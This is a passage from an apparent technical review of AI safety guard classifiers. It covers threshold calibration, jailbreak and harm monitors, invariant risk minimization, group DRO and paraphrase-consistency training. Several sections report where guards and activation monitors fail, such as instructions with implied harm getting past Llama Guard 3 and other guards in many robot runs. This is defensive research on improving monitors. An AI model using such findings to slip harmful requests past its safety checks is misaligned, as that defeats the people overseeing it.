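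Most of those misses come from the threshold. Karne and Balaji set it to allow 1% false positives, but they had only 40 to 47 harmless instructions for each version of the probe, so the threshold was just above the highest harmless score. Instructions with announced harm scored 0.82 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, so at least 64% of them scored above 0.5. A single unusual harmless instruction could still put the threshold above nearly all of these scores. With 45 random harmless examples, a threshold set this way has a 95% chance of giving an actual false-positive rate between about 0.06% and 8%, which is far too wide a range for a 1% target. Karne and Balaji call these flag rates only indicative.

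The three text guards had thresholds based on 10,000 harmless chat prompts. Karne and Balaji then reset the thresholds on 71 harmless robot instructions from another dataset, so that each guard flagged one instruction, or 1.4%.

| Guard and type of harm | AUC | Flagged, chat threshold | Flagged, robot threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, stated | 0.98 | 33% | 84% |
| WildGuard, stated | 0.98 | 0% | 53% |
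| Qwen3Guard, stated | 0.99 | 2% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3, implied | 0.84 | 6% | 27% |
| WildGuard, implied | 0.95 | 0% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard, implied | 0.74 | 0% | 4% |

For stated harm, the threshold was the main problem. Qwen3Guard still flagged only 14%, but that result depends on how it treats a single harmless instruction. When Karne and Balaji allowed it to flag two of the 71 harmless instructions instead of one, the share of runs in which the robot completed the task without a flag fell from 85% to 19%.

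Implied harm was harder to recover. Even at a false positive rate of about 10%, 62% of runs got past Llama Guard 3, 33% got past Qwen3Guard, and 13% got past WildGuard. Ambiguity explains little of this, since human annotators saw harmful intent in 82% of the implied instructions and 10% of the controls.

The study varied how openly the instructions expressed harm, so it does not isolate the effect of format. Vocabulary may also explain part of the probes' success on the original models, because a classifier using only word counts had an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00.

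### Comparing classifiers at the same false-positive rate

Any classifier can catch more by flagging more, so recall alone does not show which of two classifiers is better when their false-positive rates differ. A classifier with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a $d'$ of 1.81. One with 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate has a $d'$ of 2.31, so it may discriminate better despite its lower recall.

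Setting the same target false-positive rate for both classifiers is not enough if the thresholds are calibrated on texts unlike those the classifiers will be used on. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on curated instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector's actual false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. Calibrating on an equally small set of real prompts gave a lower rate, so the number of examples does not explain the excess false positives.

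Resetting the thresholds on real prompts also lowered detection. A linear probe on Llama 2 had caught 95% of attacks on average while flagging 20% of harmless user prompts. With the new threshold, it caught 71% of attacks and flagged 4% of harmless prompts. When many scores lie close together, small differences in the false-positive rate can greatly change how many attacks are caught. Another detector caught 11% of one family of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

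Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared harm monitors with models' own refusals in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 15 models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that harmful requests looked more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The main monitor, Latent Guard, measures whether activations are closer to the average for harmful or for harmless prompts.

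| Detector | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, activations at the end of the request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Linear probe, activations at the end of the request | 0.81 | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, activations just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |

On familiar data, the activation monitors all had an AUC of at least 0.998. The fall to 0.62 means that harmful requests no longer reliably scored above harmless ones, and the 23% was measured after the threshold had been reset. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class reached 0.81, so the activations still contained useful information. Training Latent Guard on the same examples raised its AUC only to 0.65, so a substantial improvement required a different kind of classifier as well as more data.

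Latent Guard has the best result in the table, but it is not an independent check on the model it monitors. On prompts that some models refused and others answered, its scores just before the reply tracked that model's decision. Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, which also accounts for part of Latent Guard's advantage. In a sample of 135 harmful prompts that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

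Even matched false-positive rates can mislead if the harmless texts are unrepresentative. When the rates were matched on all the harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 2 percentage points less than the models' refusals did. When they were matched only on harmless prompts with alarming words, it caught 47 points more. But at that second threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4%. A fair comparison therefore requires matching the rates on the same set of harmless texts, mixed in roughly the proportions expected in use.

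### Recalibration and labels from the new format

Recalibration changes the confidence attached to a score. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the calibration error of nine guards from 2023 and 2024 on public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The original Llama Guard's error ranged from 9% to 68% across prompt datasets. On responses to jailbreaks, WildGuard's error was 9% when the model Qwen wrote the responses and 37% when Koala did. A guard that reports 95% confidence can therefore be right more often on some inputs than on others.

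A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the difference $s$ between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits by a number $T$:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}$$

With $T=2$, the flatmate request's difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 68% instead of 82%. The scores stay in the same order, so this cannot help a classifier that no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 also stays the same, so recall there does not improve. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ using labelled XSTest prompts and applied it to the other datasets. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

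They also tried a method that uses unlabelled texts from the new dataset to estimate and remove a guard's bias towards one verdict. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, it raised WildGuard's error from 4.4% to 25.2%. Without labels, the method cannot distinguish a guard that is biased towards "unsafe" from a dataset that is mostly unsafe. Similarly, low scores on a new format such as tool logs could mean that the format lowers the scores or that few of the logs are harmful.

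Setting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate requires only labelled harmless examples from the new format, but a 1% target requires far more than a few dozen. Checking whether the classifier still scores harmful requests above harmless ones requires harmful examples too. Unless training has made scores comparable across formats, each format needs its own threshold, and the system must recognize which format it has received.

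## Invariant risk minimization applied to formats

A new threshold cannot help a classifier that no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones in an unfamiliar format. It needs to use different features, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method for finding them. IRM compares several environments and favors features whose link to the label is the same in all of them. For safety classifiers, the hope is that signs of harm mean the same thing in every data source, while the links between harm and short questions, or between safety and tool logs, vary enough for IRM to identify them as shortcuts.

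### The objective and its practical version

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a classifier into a representation $\Phi$, which turns a text into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a score. Training has to solve

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

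Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ first and then $w$. The sum is close to what ordinary training minimizes. Invariant risk minimization adds the condition that $w$ must have the lowest loss in each environment separately, among all final classifiers $\bar w$ that use the same features.

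A representation that includes a format cue breaks this condition if the cue's reliability varies across environments. The best final classifier gives the cue a large weight where it is reliable and a smaller weight where it is less reliable, so no single $w$ is best in all environments. A representation that leaves the cue out can satisfy the condition.

Solving this exactly is impractical, because every change to $\Phi$ requires finding the best final classifier for each environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

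$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Now $\Phi$ produces the score itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies every score. It is called a "dummy" classifier because it stays at 1 throughout training. The gradient $\nabla$ measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1. A negative gradient means that larger, more confident scores would lower the loss there, and a positive one means that smaller scores would. Squaring the gradient penalizes both cases, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, so $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the ordinary loss.

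### Two cues in two environments

Suppose a guard is trained on two environments of equal size, with half the texts in each harmful, and can use two cues. The harm cue is an imperfect sign of what a text asks for, and it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. The format cue marks bare questions as harmful and tool logs as harmless, and it matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second.

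If the guard may use only one cue, ERM selects the format, which is right 80% of the time in the pooled data. If the guard may use both cues and they err independently, ERM gives the format cue a weight of ln 4 (1.39) and the harm cue a weight of ln 3 (1.10), so the verdict still follows the format whenever the cues disagree. In a new environment where the format cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the guard is right 10% of the time.

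For a predictor that gives every text a score of $+a$ or $-a$ according to one cue, the IRMv1 gradient has a simple form. If the cue agrees with the label a share $p_e$ of the time, the gradient is

$$a\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} - p_e\right)$$

The fraction is the predictor's confidence. With log-odds fitted to the pooled data, the format predictor is 80% confident, which is too low for the first environment, where it is right 90% of the time, and too high for the second, where it is right 70% of the time. Its gradient is 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.9) ≈ −0.139 in the first environment and 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.7) ≈ +0.139 in the second. The harm predictor is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both environments, so its gradient is zero in both.

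| | Harm cue | Format cue |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, first environment | 0.562 | 0.362 |
| Loss, second environment | 0.562 | 0.639 |
| Sum of losses | 1.125 | 1.001 |
| Sum of squared gradients | 0 | 0.038 |
| IRMv1 objective, λ = 1 | 1.125 | 1.039 |
| IRMv1 objective, λ = 10 | 1.125 | 1.385 |
| Accuracy where format agrees 10% of the time | 75% | 10% |

The format predictor's loss is lower by 0.124. Dividing that by its penalty of 0.0384 gives 3.2, so any $\lambda$ above about 3.2 reverses the choice between these two fixed predictors. Training could also reduce the format predictor's penalty by shrinking its scores, which would raise this threshold to about 3.7.

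The same reversal occurs in Arjovsky and colleagues' best-known experiment, which uses colored images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. Its color matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. ERM classified 17% of the test images correctly and IRM 67%, while a network trained on gray images reached 73%.

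Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because the format predictor is still more accurate, at 80% to 75%, on held-out data from the two training environments. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on such data will set it near zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same problem when they tested on each of the three colored-digit environments in turn. When they chose settings on data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they chose settings on data from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. A guard developer would likewise need some labelled examples from a format where the shortcut fails to choose $\lambda$ well.

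IRM also discards information that may be useful. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a stable feature as one that gives the same probability of each label in every environment, and notes that unstable features can still improve accuracy within an environment. In the first environment above, the format cue alone is right 90% of the time. The paper proposes relearning the unstable features in each new environment, using the stable classifier's predictions as provisional labels. The method's guarantee requires the stable and unstable features to be independent once the label and environment are known. Formats that make harm harder to detect would violate this condition.

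### Text classifiers with reversed shortcuts

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for text. It distinguishes three ways a shortcut can arise, each with a plausible counterpart in a guard's training data.

- The label can produce the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" that matched the class 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. People who write harmful test prompts from a fixed template create a similar clue.
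- A hidden common cause can affect both the label and the shortcut. In a guard's data, the topic of cybersecurity could make both harmful requests and computer code more common.
- Selection can link two things that are otherwise unrelated. For film descriptions, the shortcut was length, and the researchers kept mostly the examples in which length matched the genre. A safety dataset has this fault if its collectors keep short harmful prompts and long harmless documents.

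The tasks were to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sort news by topic, and tell thrillers from romances by their plots. In every test, the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. The table gives accuracy with ERM and then with IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
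| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points, but lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked. The gain was larger when the strength of the shortcut differed more between the two training environments. When the strength was the same in both, IRM behaved like ERM.

Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ because it did best or nearly best in most conditions on the reversed test data, so the gains are somewhat optimistic. In their search over $\lambda$ values, ERM beat every IRM setting in all 12 conditions with a hidden common cause, which conflicts with the middle row of the table. The search averaged over several shortcut strengths, so weaker shortcuts may explain the difference.

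Two further experiments tested more realistic shortcuts. The first used the real association between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

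In the second experiment, actors' names became a shortcut for the sentiment of film reviews. Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the name was misleading, ERM classified 57% of reviews correctly and IRM with $\lambda = 100$ classified 67% correctly, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%. A smaller $\lambda$ of 10 slightly improved overall accuracy on the test data but left much of the dependence on names. A language model already associates these actors with certain kinds of film, so suppressing the names may also suppress some real information about sentiment. Format cues could pose the same problem for a guard, because a tool log can contain evidence of harm as well as a recognizable layout.

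Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model that they kept frozen. This seriously limits how far their results apply to guards made by fine-tuning a whole model. It matters less for activation probes, which are also small classifiers on top of a frozen model. The tests are also extreme because they reverse the shortcut completely, while a new format is more likely to weaken it.

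### Toxic comments

Six years earlier, Adragna and colleagues had tried IRM on a task much closer to a guard model's. They built two training environments from the Civil Comments dataset. Mentions of an identity agreed with the toxic label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Identity mentioned | ERM, training environments | IRM, training environments | ERM, reversed test | IRM, reversed test |
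|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM helped for three of the four identities, but its accuracy stayed far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a classifier that didn't use the shortcut. They also chose their settings partly based on accuracy in the test environment.

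To find out what IRM had learned, Adragna and colleagues represented each comment first by the sum of its word vectors and then by their average. Only the sum tends to grow with the length of the comment. IRM's accuracy was 62% with the sums and 50% with the averages, which is the same as guessing. It had apparently replaced the identity shortcut with comment length, which happened to have the same link to toxicity in all three environments.

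Adding documents or tool output makes an input longer without changing how harmful it is. If every training environment has short harmful texts and long harmless ones, in the same proportions, the IRM penalty does not discourage a guard from using length to predict harm.

### How many environments IRM needs

Environments that differ in one respect can expose only the shortcuts involved in that difference. Arjovsky and colleagues give the simplest example of failure, splitting one dataset at random. Both halves have the same distribution, so every shortcut is equally reliable in each. Their guarantee applies to linear models and requires more environments as the number of parameters grows, although two were often enough in their experiments.

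Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derived a sharper limit. In their model, each example has some features whose relation to the label is fixed and $d_e$ features whose relation to it varies between environments. With $E$ training environments and a linear classifier, solving the IRM objective gives the right predictor if

$$E > d_e$$

With fewer environments, the solution still depends on varying features. A predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the correct one.

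Format comprises several features that can vary separately, such as length, number of turns, role labels, punctuation, code and the field names in a log. If a guard's data contained 30 such features, then under the linear result, training would require at least 31 suitably different environments. The successful experiments with two environments don't contradict this limit, because each had one deliberately planted shortcut.

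Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for nonlinear classifiers. Some predictor nearly minimizes the penalized objective and almost matches the correct predictor on the training distribution, yet behaves like ERM in environments far enough from the training ones. If the varying features reverse their relation to the label there, this predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't establish how often training would find such a predictor.

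*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) shows that the gap between IRMv1 and the full IRM objective can make IRMv1 generalize worse than ERM, and that IRM is very sensitive to sampling. This sensitivity may come from chance variation in how well a cue matches the label. In an environment with 200 texts, for example, the measured agreement of a cue that matches the harm label 75% of the time will typically be off by about three percentage points. The penalty then treats a perfectly stable cue as slightly unstable, and a large $\lambda$ magnifies the error.

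### Results without planted shortcuts

IRM has done poorly when the differences between environments occur naturally. *WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with real changes of source, such as new hospitals, camera locations and reviewers. It compares ERM with IRM on nine of them, and IRM did worse on eight. For reviewers not in the training set, accuracy at the tenth percentile of reviewers was 53.8% with ERM and 52.4% with IRM. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, IRM's score was less than half ERM's.

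The exception was a version of Civil Comments, where accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments was 56.0% with ERM and 66.3% with IRM. But the benchmark's version of IRM also trained the model on more examples from the minority group, and *WILDS* attributes the gain to that. So the largest toxicity result for IRM on this benchmark is evidence for rebalancing the data.

Results are similar on DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection of seven image tasks. With settings chosen on the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. None of the eight special methods beat ERM's average by more than one point. *ERM++* (2023) later outperformed the recent special methods on DomainBed by further tuning ordinary training. Most of these tasks do not contain a strong shortcut that reverses, so they are a poor test of IRM when one exists. They are a better guide to what happens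 when a developer simply labels the available datasets as environments.

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM at stages between toy problems and natural text. The task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In an artificial version, each "sentence" was a single letter, and an extra letter added to the second one served as the shortcut. When the shortcut was reversed at test time, IRM scored 100% and ERM 0%. They then planted marker words in a real dataset and fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on two environments where the marker matched the label 70% and 90% of the time.

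| Marker in the test | ERM | IRM | Trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label 80% of the time | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| No information about the label | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Always wrong | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

IRM's advantage was two points when the marker became uninformative and about four when it was always wrong. Dranker and colleagues suggest that ERM gained little from depending on the marker, because the real content of the sentences predicted the label better. They conclude that IRM tends to outperform ERM when the shortcut is strong and affects many examples, and the training set is large. Otherwise, IRM was less stable and ERM did better.

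The benefit of IRM also depended on the choice of environments. In Grunenwald and colleagues' summary of this work, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when Dranker and colleagues constructed environments that differed in a known bias. This is a reason to doubt that existing safety datasets will serve as environments for guards just because they have different names and layouts.

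### Training on the worst group

The main rival to IRM is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It divides the training data into groups $g$ and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; R^g(f)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) fails when applied naively to large networks. A large network can fit every training example, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve. With strong regularization, meaning a larger penalty on the weights or stopping training earlier, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

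The result depends on what counts as a group. If the groups are the two environments in the earlier example, group DRO concentrates on the second, where the format cue is less reliable. The best predictor there still uses both cues. It assigns an 88% probability of harm when both cues point to harm, but only 56% when the harm cue does and the format cue doesn't. At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict follows the harm cue. At 0.7, the guard flags a text only when both cues point to harm. Where the format cue agrees with the label 10% of the time, recall would then be 7.5%, compared with 75% for the harm cue alone.

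Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, worst-case training is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the training losses. Worst-case training can protect against mixtures of known environments, but it does not single out a stable feature, which IRM is designed to do.

Grouping the texts by both format and label would give four groups, harmful questions, harmless questions, harmful logs and harmless logs, and would change the outcome. Relying on format lowers the loss for two of these groups and raises it for the other two, so the predictor with the lowest worst-group loss ignores format and uses only the harm cue. On the toxicity task in *WILDS*, group DRO reached 70.0% on the worst group, ahead of IRM, but it also failed to beat ERM on the benchmark's other datasets.

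If a developer can name the formats and fill all four groups, balancing the groups is even simpler. Format then doesn't help ERM predict harm, because requests in each format are equally likely to be harmful. IRM has a potential advantage only for shortcuts that nobody has identified, since it requires a label for each example's environment but doesn't require the developer to know which feature is misleading. It also needs the most varied data for those shortcuts.

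### What a guard's training set would need

No published study appears to have trained a guard model with IRM and tested it on new formats. Guard researchers know of IRM, since *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a paper on training guards for semantic robustness, cites it. IRM was not among the repairs that failed on Fomin's prompt-attack probes. The closest evidence comes from the toxicity experiments, which concern identity terms rather than formats.

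The objective itself nevertheless determines what a fair test would require. The following data match the two-cue example.

| Environment | Harmful questions | Harmful tool logs | Harmless questions | Harmless tool logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Second | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 |

Each environment contains both formats, and each format contains both labels. Half the texts in each environment are harmful, but the share of logs that are harmful changes from 10% to 30% across environments. The IRM penalty can detect this variation.

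The alternative of making each format its own environment, with questions in one and logs in the other, fails if the formats have different shares of harmful texts. A classifier that recognizes logs can lower its scores for all of them and so have the right confidence in both environments. Its gradients are then zero, so the penalty does not discourage it from using format. A classifier that ignores format would be overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, so IRM would penalize it, even though IRM is supposed to encourage classifiers to ignore format.

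The proportion of harmful texts must also stay the same because it affects how strongly the cue indicates harm. As in the earlier pool of questions and documents, the same cue can imply a 75% chance of harm where half the texts are harmful but only 25% where a tenth are. Grunenwald and colleagues describe this as a structural difficulty for IRM in tasks where the label helps to produce the text, and they kept their classes balanced to avoid it. The proportion often differs greatly between safety datasets. Many in Fomin's benchmark contain only attacks or only harmless text, and on these a classifier that identifies the dataset has almost no loss and almost no penalty.

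If harm is harder to detect in some formats, the mix of formats should also stay fixed across environments. A harm cue that is right 90% of the time in questions and 60% in logs is right 75% of the time when half the texts are logs, but only 66% when 80% are logs. IRM would then treat the harm cue as unstable even though nothing about harm had changed. The table avoids this with 500 questions and 500 logs in each environment.

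Existing data will rarely fall into such a pattern, but a developer could adapt Dranker and colleagues' method of constructing environments, which starts by training a limited model that receives only the suspected shortcut. For a guard, that model could receive a text's length, number of turns and layout, but not its wording. The developer would sort the training texts by whether this model predicts their labels correctly, then draw environments with different shares of correctly predicted texts, while keeping the classes and formats balanced. The method can vary only shortcuts that the limited model can use.

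Resampling cannot add harmful examples in a format that has none. Suppose every tool log in both environments is harmless. A classifier can give all logs a score of −10, or a probability of harm of about 0.005%. In either environment, the loss on each log is then about 0.00005 and its contribution to the gradient about 0.0005. The rule "a tool log is safe" is fully accurate in both environments, so IRM does not remove it, and the classifier learns nothing about harm in logs.

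Adding ten more environments of harmless logs would only confirm the rule. ERM and group DRO would not remove it either, because no training example contradicts it. The developer has to add logs in which an agent does something harmful, and for IRM to work, the share of these harmful logs must differ between environments.

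## Training on matched versions of the same case

A developer whose training set has no harmful tool logs can create some by rewriting harmful cases already in the set. For example, the flatmate request can be rewritten as a conversation and as an agent log, both with the original label. If a guard gives the original request a 90% probability of harm and the log 40%, at least one of the scores is wrong, and training can penalize the gap. Invariant risk minimization relies on differences in cues' reliability between environments to identify the misleading ones. A matched pair keeps the harm fixed and changes only the presentation, so the guard should ignore any cue that explains the gap. The penalty doesn't require the correct label, because it depends only on the guard's scores.

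### Counterfactual invariance

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a property $Z$ if its prediction for a text would stay the same if only $Z$ changed. The goal here is format invariance, where $Z$ is the format.

Ordinary datasets contain each case in only one format, so nobody can check this requirement on them. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive what it implies for ordinary data, which depends on how the texts got their labels. If the label came first, as when someone writes harmful prompts to order, an invariant classifier's scores for harmful texts have the same distribution in every format, and so do its scores for harmless texts. If readers labelled existing texts and a hidden common cause links format to harm, the scores for harmful and harmless texts combined have the same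 distribution in every format.

A training penalty can enforce either condition, but choosing the wrong one can make the classifier worse. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that they became a clue to the rating. Changing the clue made some predictions flip. The penalty that suited the data cut these flips to 1.4% of predictions, while the unsuitable one got them no lower than 2.8% and reduced accuracy much more. On another set of reviews, the unsuitable penalty made the classifier more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Guard datasets often mix prompts written to order with real user messages that annotators labelled later, so neither penalty is clearly right for them.

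Even the right condition does not guarantee invariance, because it applies to groups of texts and not to individual cases. A guard could catch 80 of 100 harmful cases written as questions and 80 of the same 100 written as tool logs, but miss a different 20 each time. Its catch rate would be the same in both formats even though 40 verdicts flipped. Matched pairs expose those flips, which is why Veitch and colleagues see an advantage in training on them directly. They also warn that such pairs are hard to produce for text, and they cite a 2020 experiment by Huang, Liu and Bowman in which training on edited sentence pairs generalized no better than training on unedited ones.

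Invariance can also discard useful evidence, because a counterfactually invariant classifier has to ignore every part of the text that $Z$ influences, even a part that helps predict the label in every environment. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful to readers. Likewise, the commands and results in a tool log may be real evidence of harm. Forcing equal scores is safest when the versions contain the same evidence, which is easier to arrange for paraphrases than for versions in different formats.

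### Consistency across paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos train guards to give an AI system's response the same score however it is worded. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses to ToxiGen dataset prompts, paraphrased the responses, and discarded paraphrases it classified as having a different meaning. One guard in the study gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, so the word "unsafe" is a likely reason for the gap.

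The training uses no safety labels. For $n$ versions of a response with safety scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it computes a target $\hat p$ from the scores themselves and minimizes the average distance to it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

What the guard learns depends on the target. The table gives three possible targets for two invented sets of scores, where 1 means safe.

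| Scores of the five versions | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In the top row, the guard rates three of the five versions unsafe, but the mean is 0.55. Training towards the mean would teach it that all five are safe. The skew-aware method first converts the scores to logits and then compares their quartiles:

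$$\text{skew} = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

Here the quartiles are −0.85, −0.41 and 2.20, which gives a skew of 0.71. A positive value means a few versions look much safer than the rest, so the method uses the 25th percentile, 0.30, as the target. It uses the 75th percentile when the skew is negative and the 40th when the set is roughly symmetric.

Training towards the mean or the median made the guards more lenient. Some guards trained on the mean no longer gave any response a confidently unsafe score. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of labelled responses, fell slightly with both targets and rose with the skew-aware one. The guards' ratings before training suggest why averaging makes them more lenient. Between 59% and 80% of the responses a guard rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe, while only 0.5% to 4% of the responses rated safe had a paraphrase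 rated unsafe. Averaging within each set therefore moves unsafe ratings towards safe much more often than the reverse. The mean target also gave some of the lowest flip rates, but greater leniency can lower a flip rate by itself.

The skew-aware target is not always cautious. In the bottom row of the table it is 0.90, higher than both the mean and the median. If the two low scores were correct, training would teach the guard to misjudge all five versions instead of three. Without labels, the method cannot detect when the minority of scores is correct.

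### Flip rates before and after training

Pinneri and Louizos count a response as flipped if any of its paraphrases gets a different verdict. The table's average gives equal weight to responses that the guard first rated confidently unsafe, uncertain and confidently safe. The last two columns split all the responses at a score of 0.5.

| Guard | Average flip rate | First rated unsafe | First rated safe |
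|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

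The averages fell by 44% to 81%, but flips among responses first rated safe became more common for five of the six guards. Whether total flips rise or fall depends on the share of responses a guard rates unsafe. For the larger Llama Guard, total flips would have risen if that share was below about 10%, assuming it stayed the same after training.

Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1 to 3 points for five guards and barely changed for the smaller Granite Guardian. Pinneri and Louizos take this as evidence that training changed what the guards had learned. But a guard that had only become stricter could show the same gain, and more flips from safe to unsafe would also fit that explanation. Comparing each trained guard with the original version set to a lower flagging threshold would help distinguish the two explanations. ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50% on this two-label test, so its greater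 stability is of little use. Calibration error fell from 26–28% to 18–19% for the Llama guards but rose for both Granite guards, from 5% to 9% and from 9% to 13%.

The paper also claims that the gains carry over to styles absent from training (Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk). Training lowered 14 of the 18 flip rates reported for these styles. On responses first rated confidently unsafe, the rate fell for all six guards, including from 85% to 27% for the smaller Llama Guard. But on confidently safe responses, it rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. The larger Granite Guardian's rate also rose on uncertain responses. So the claim holds best for cases where a change of style would let unsafe text through, while some guards flag safe text more often after training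 when its style changes.

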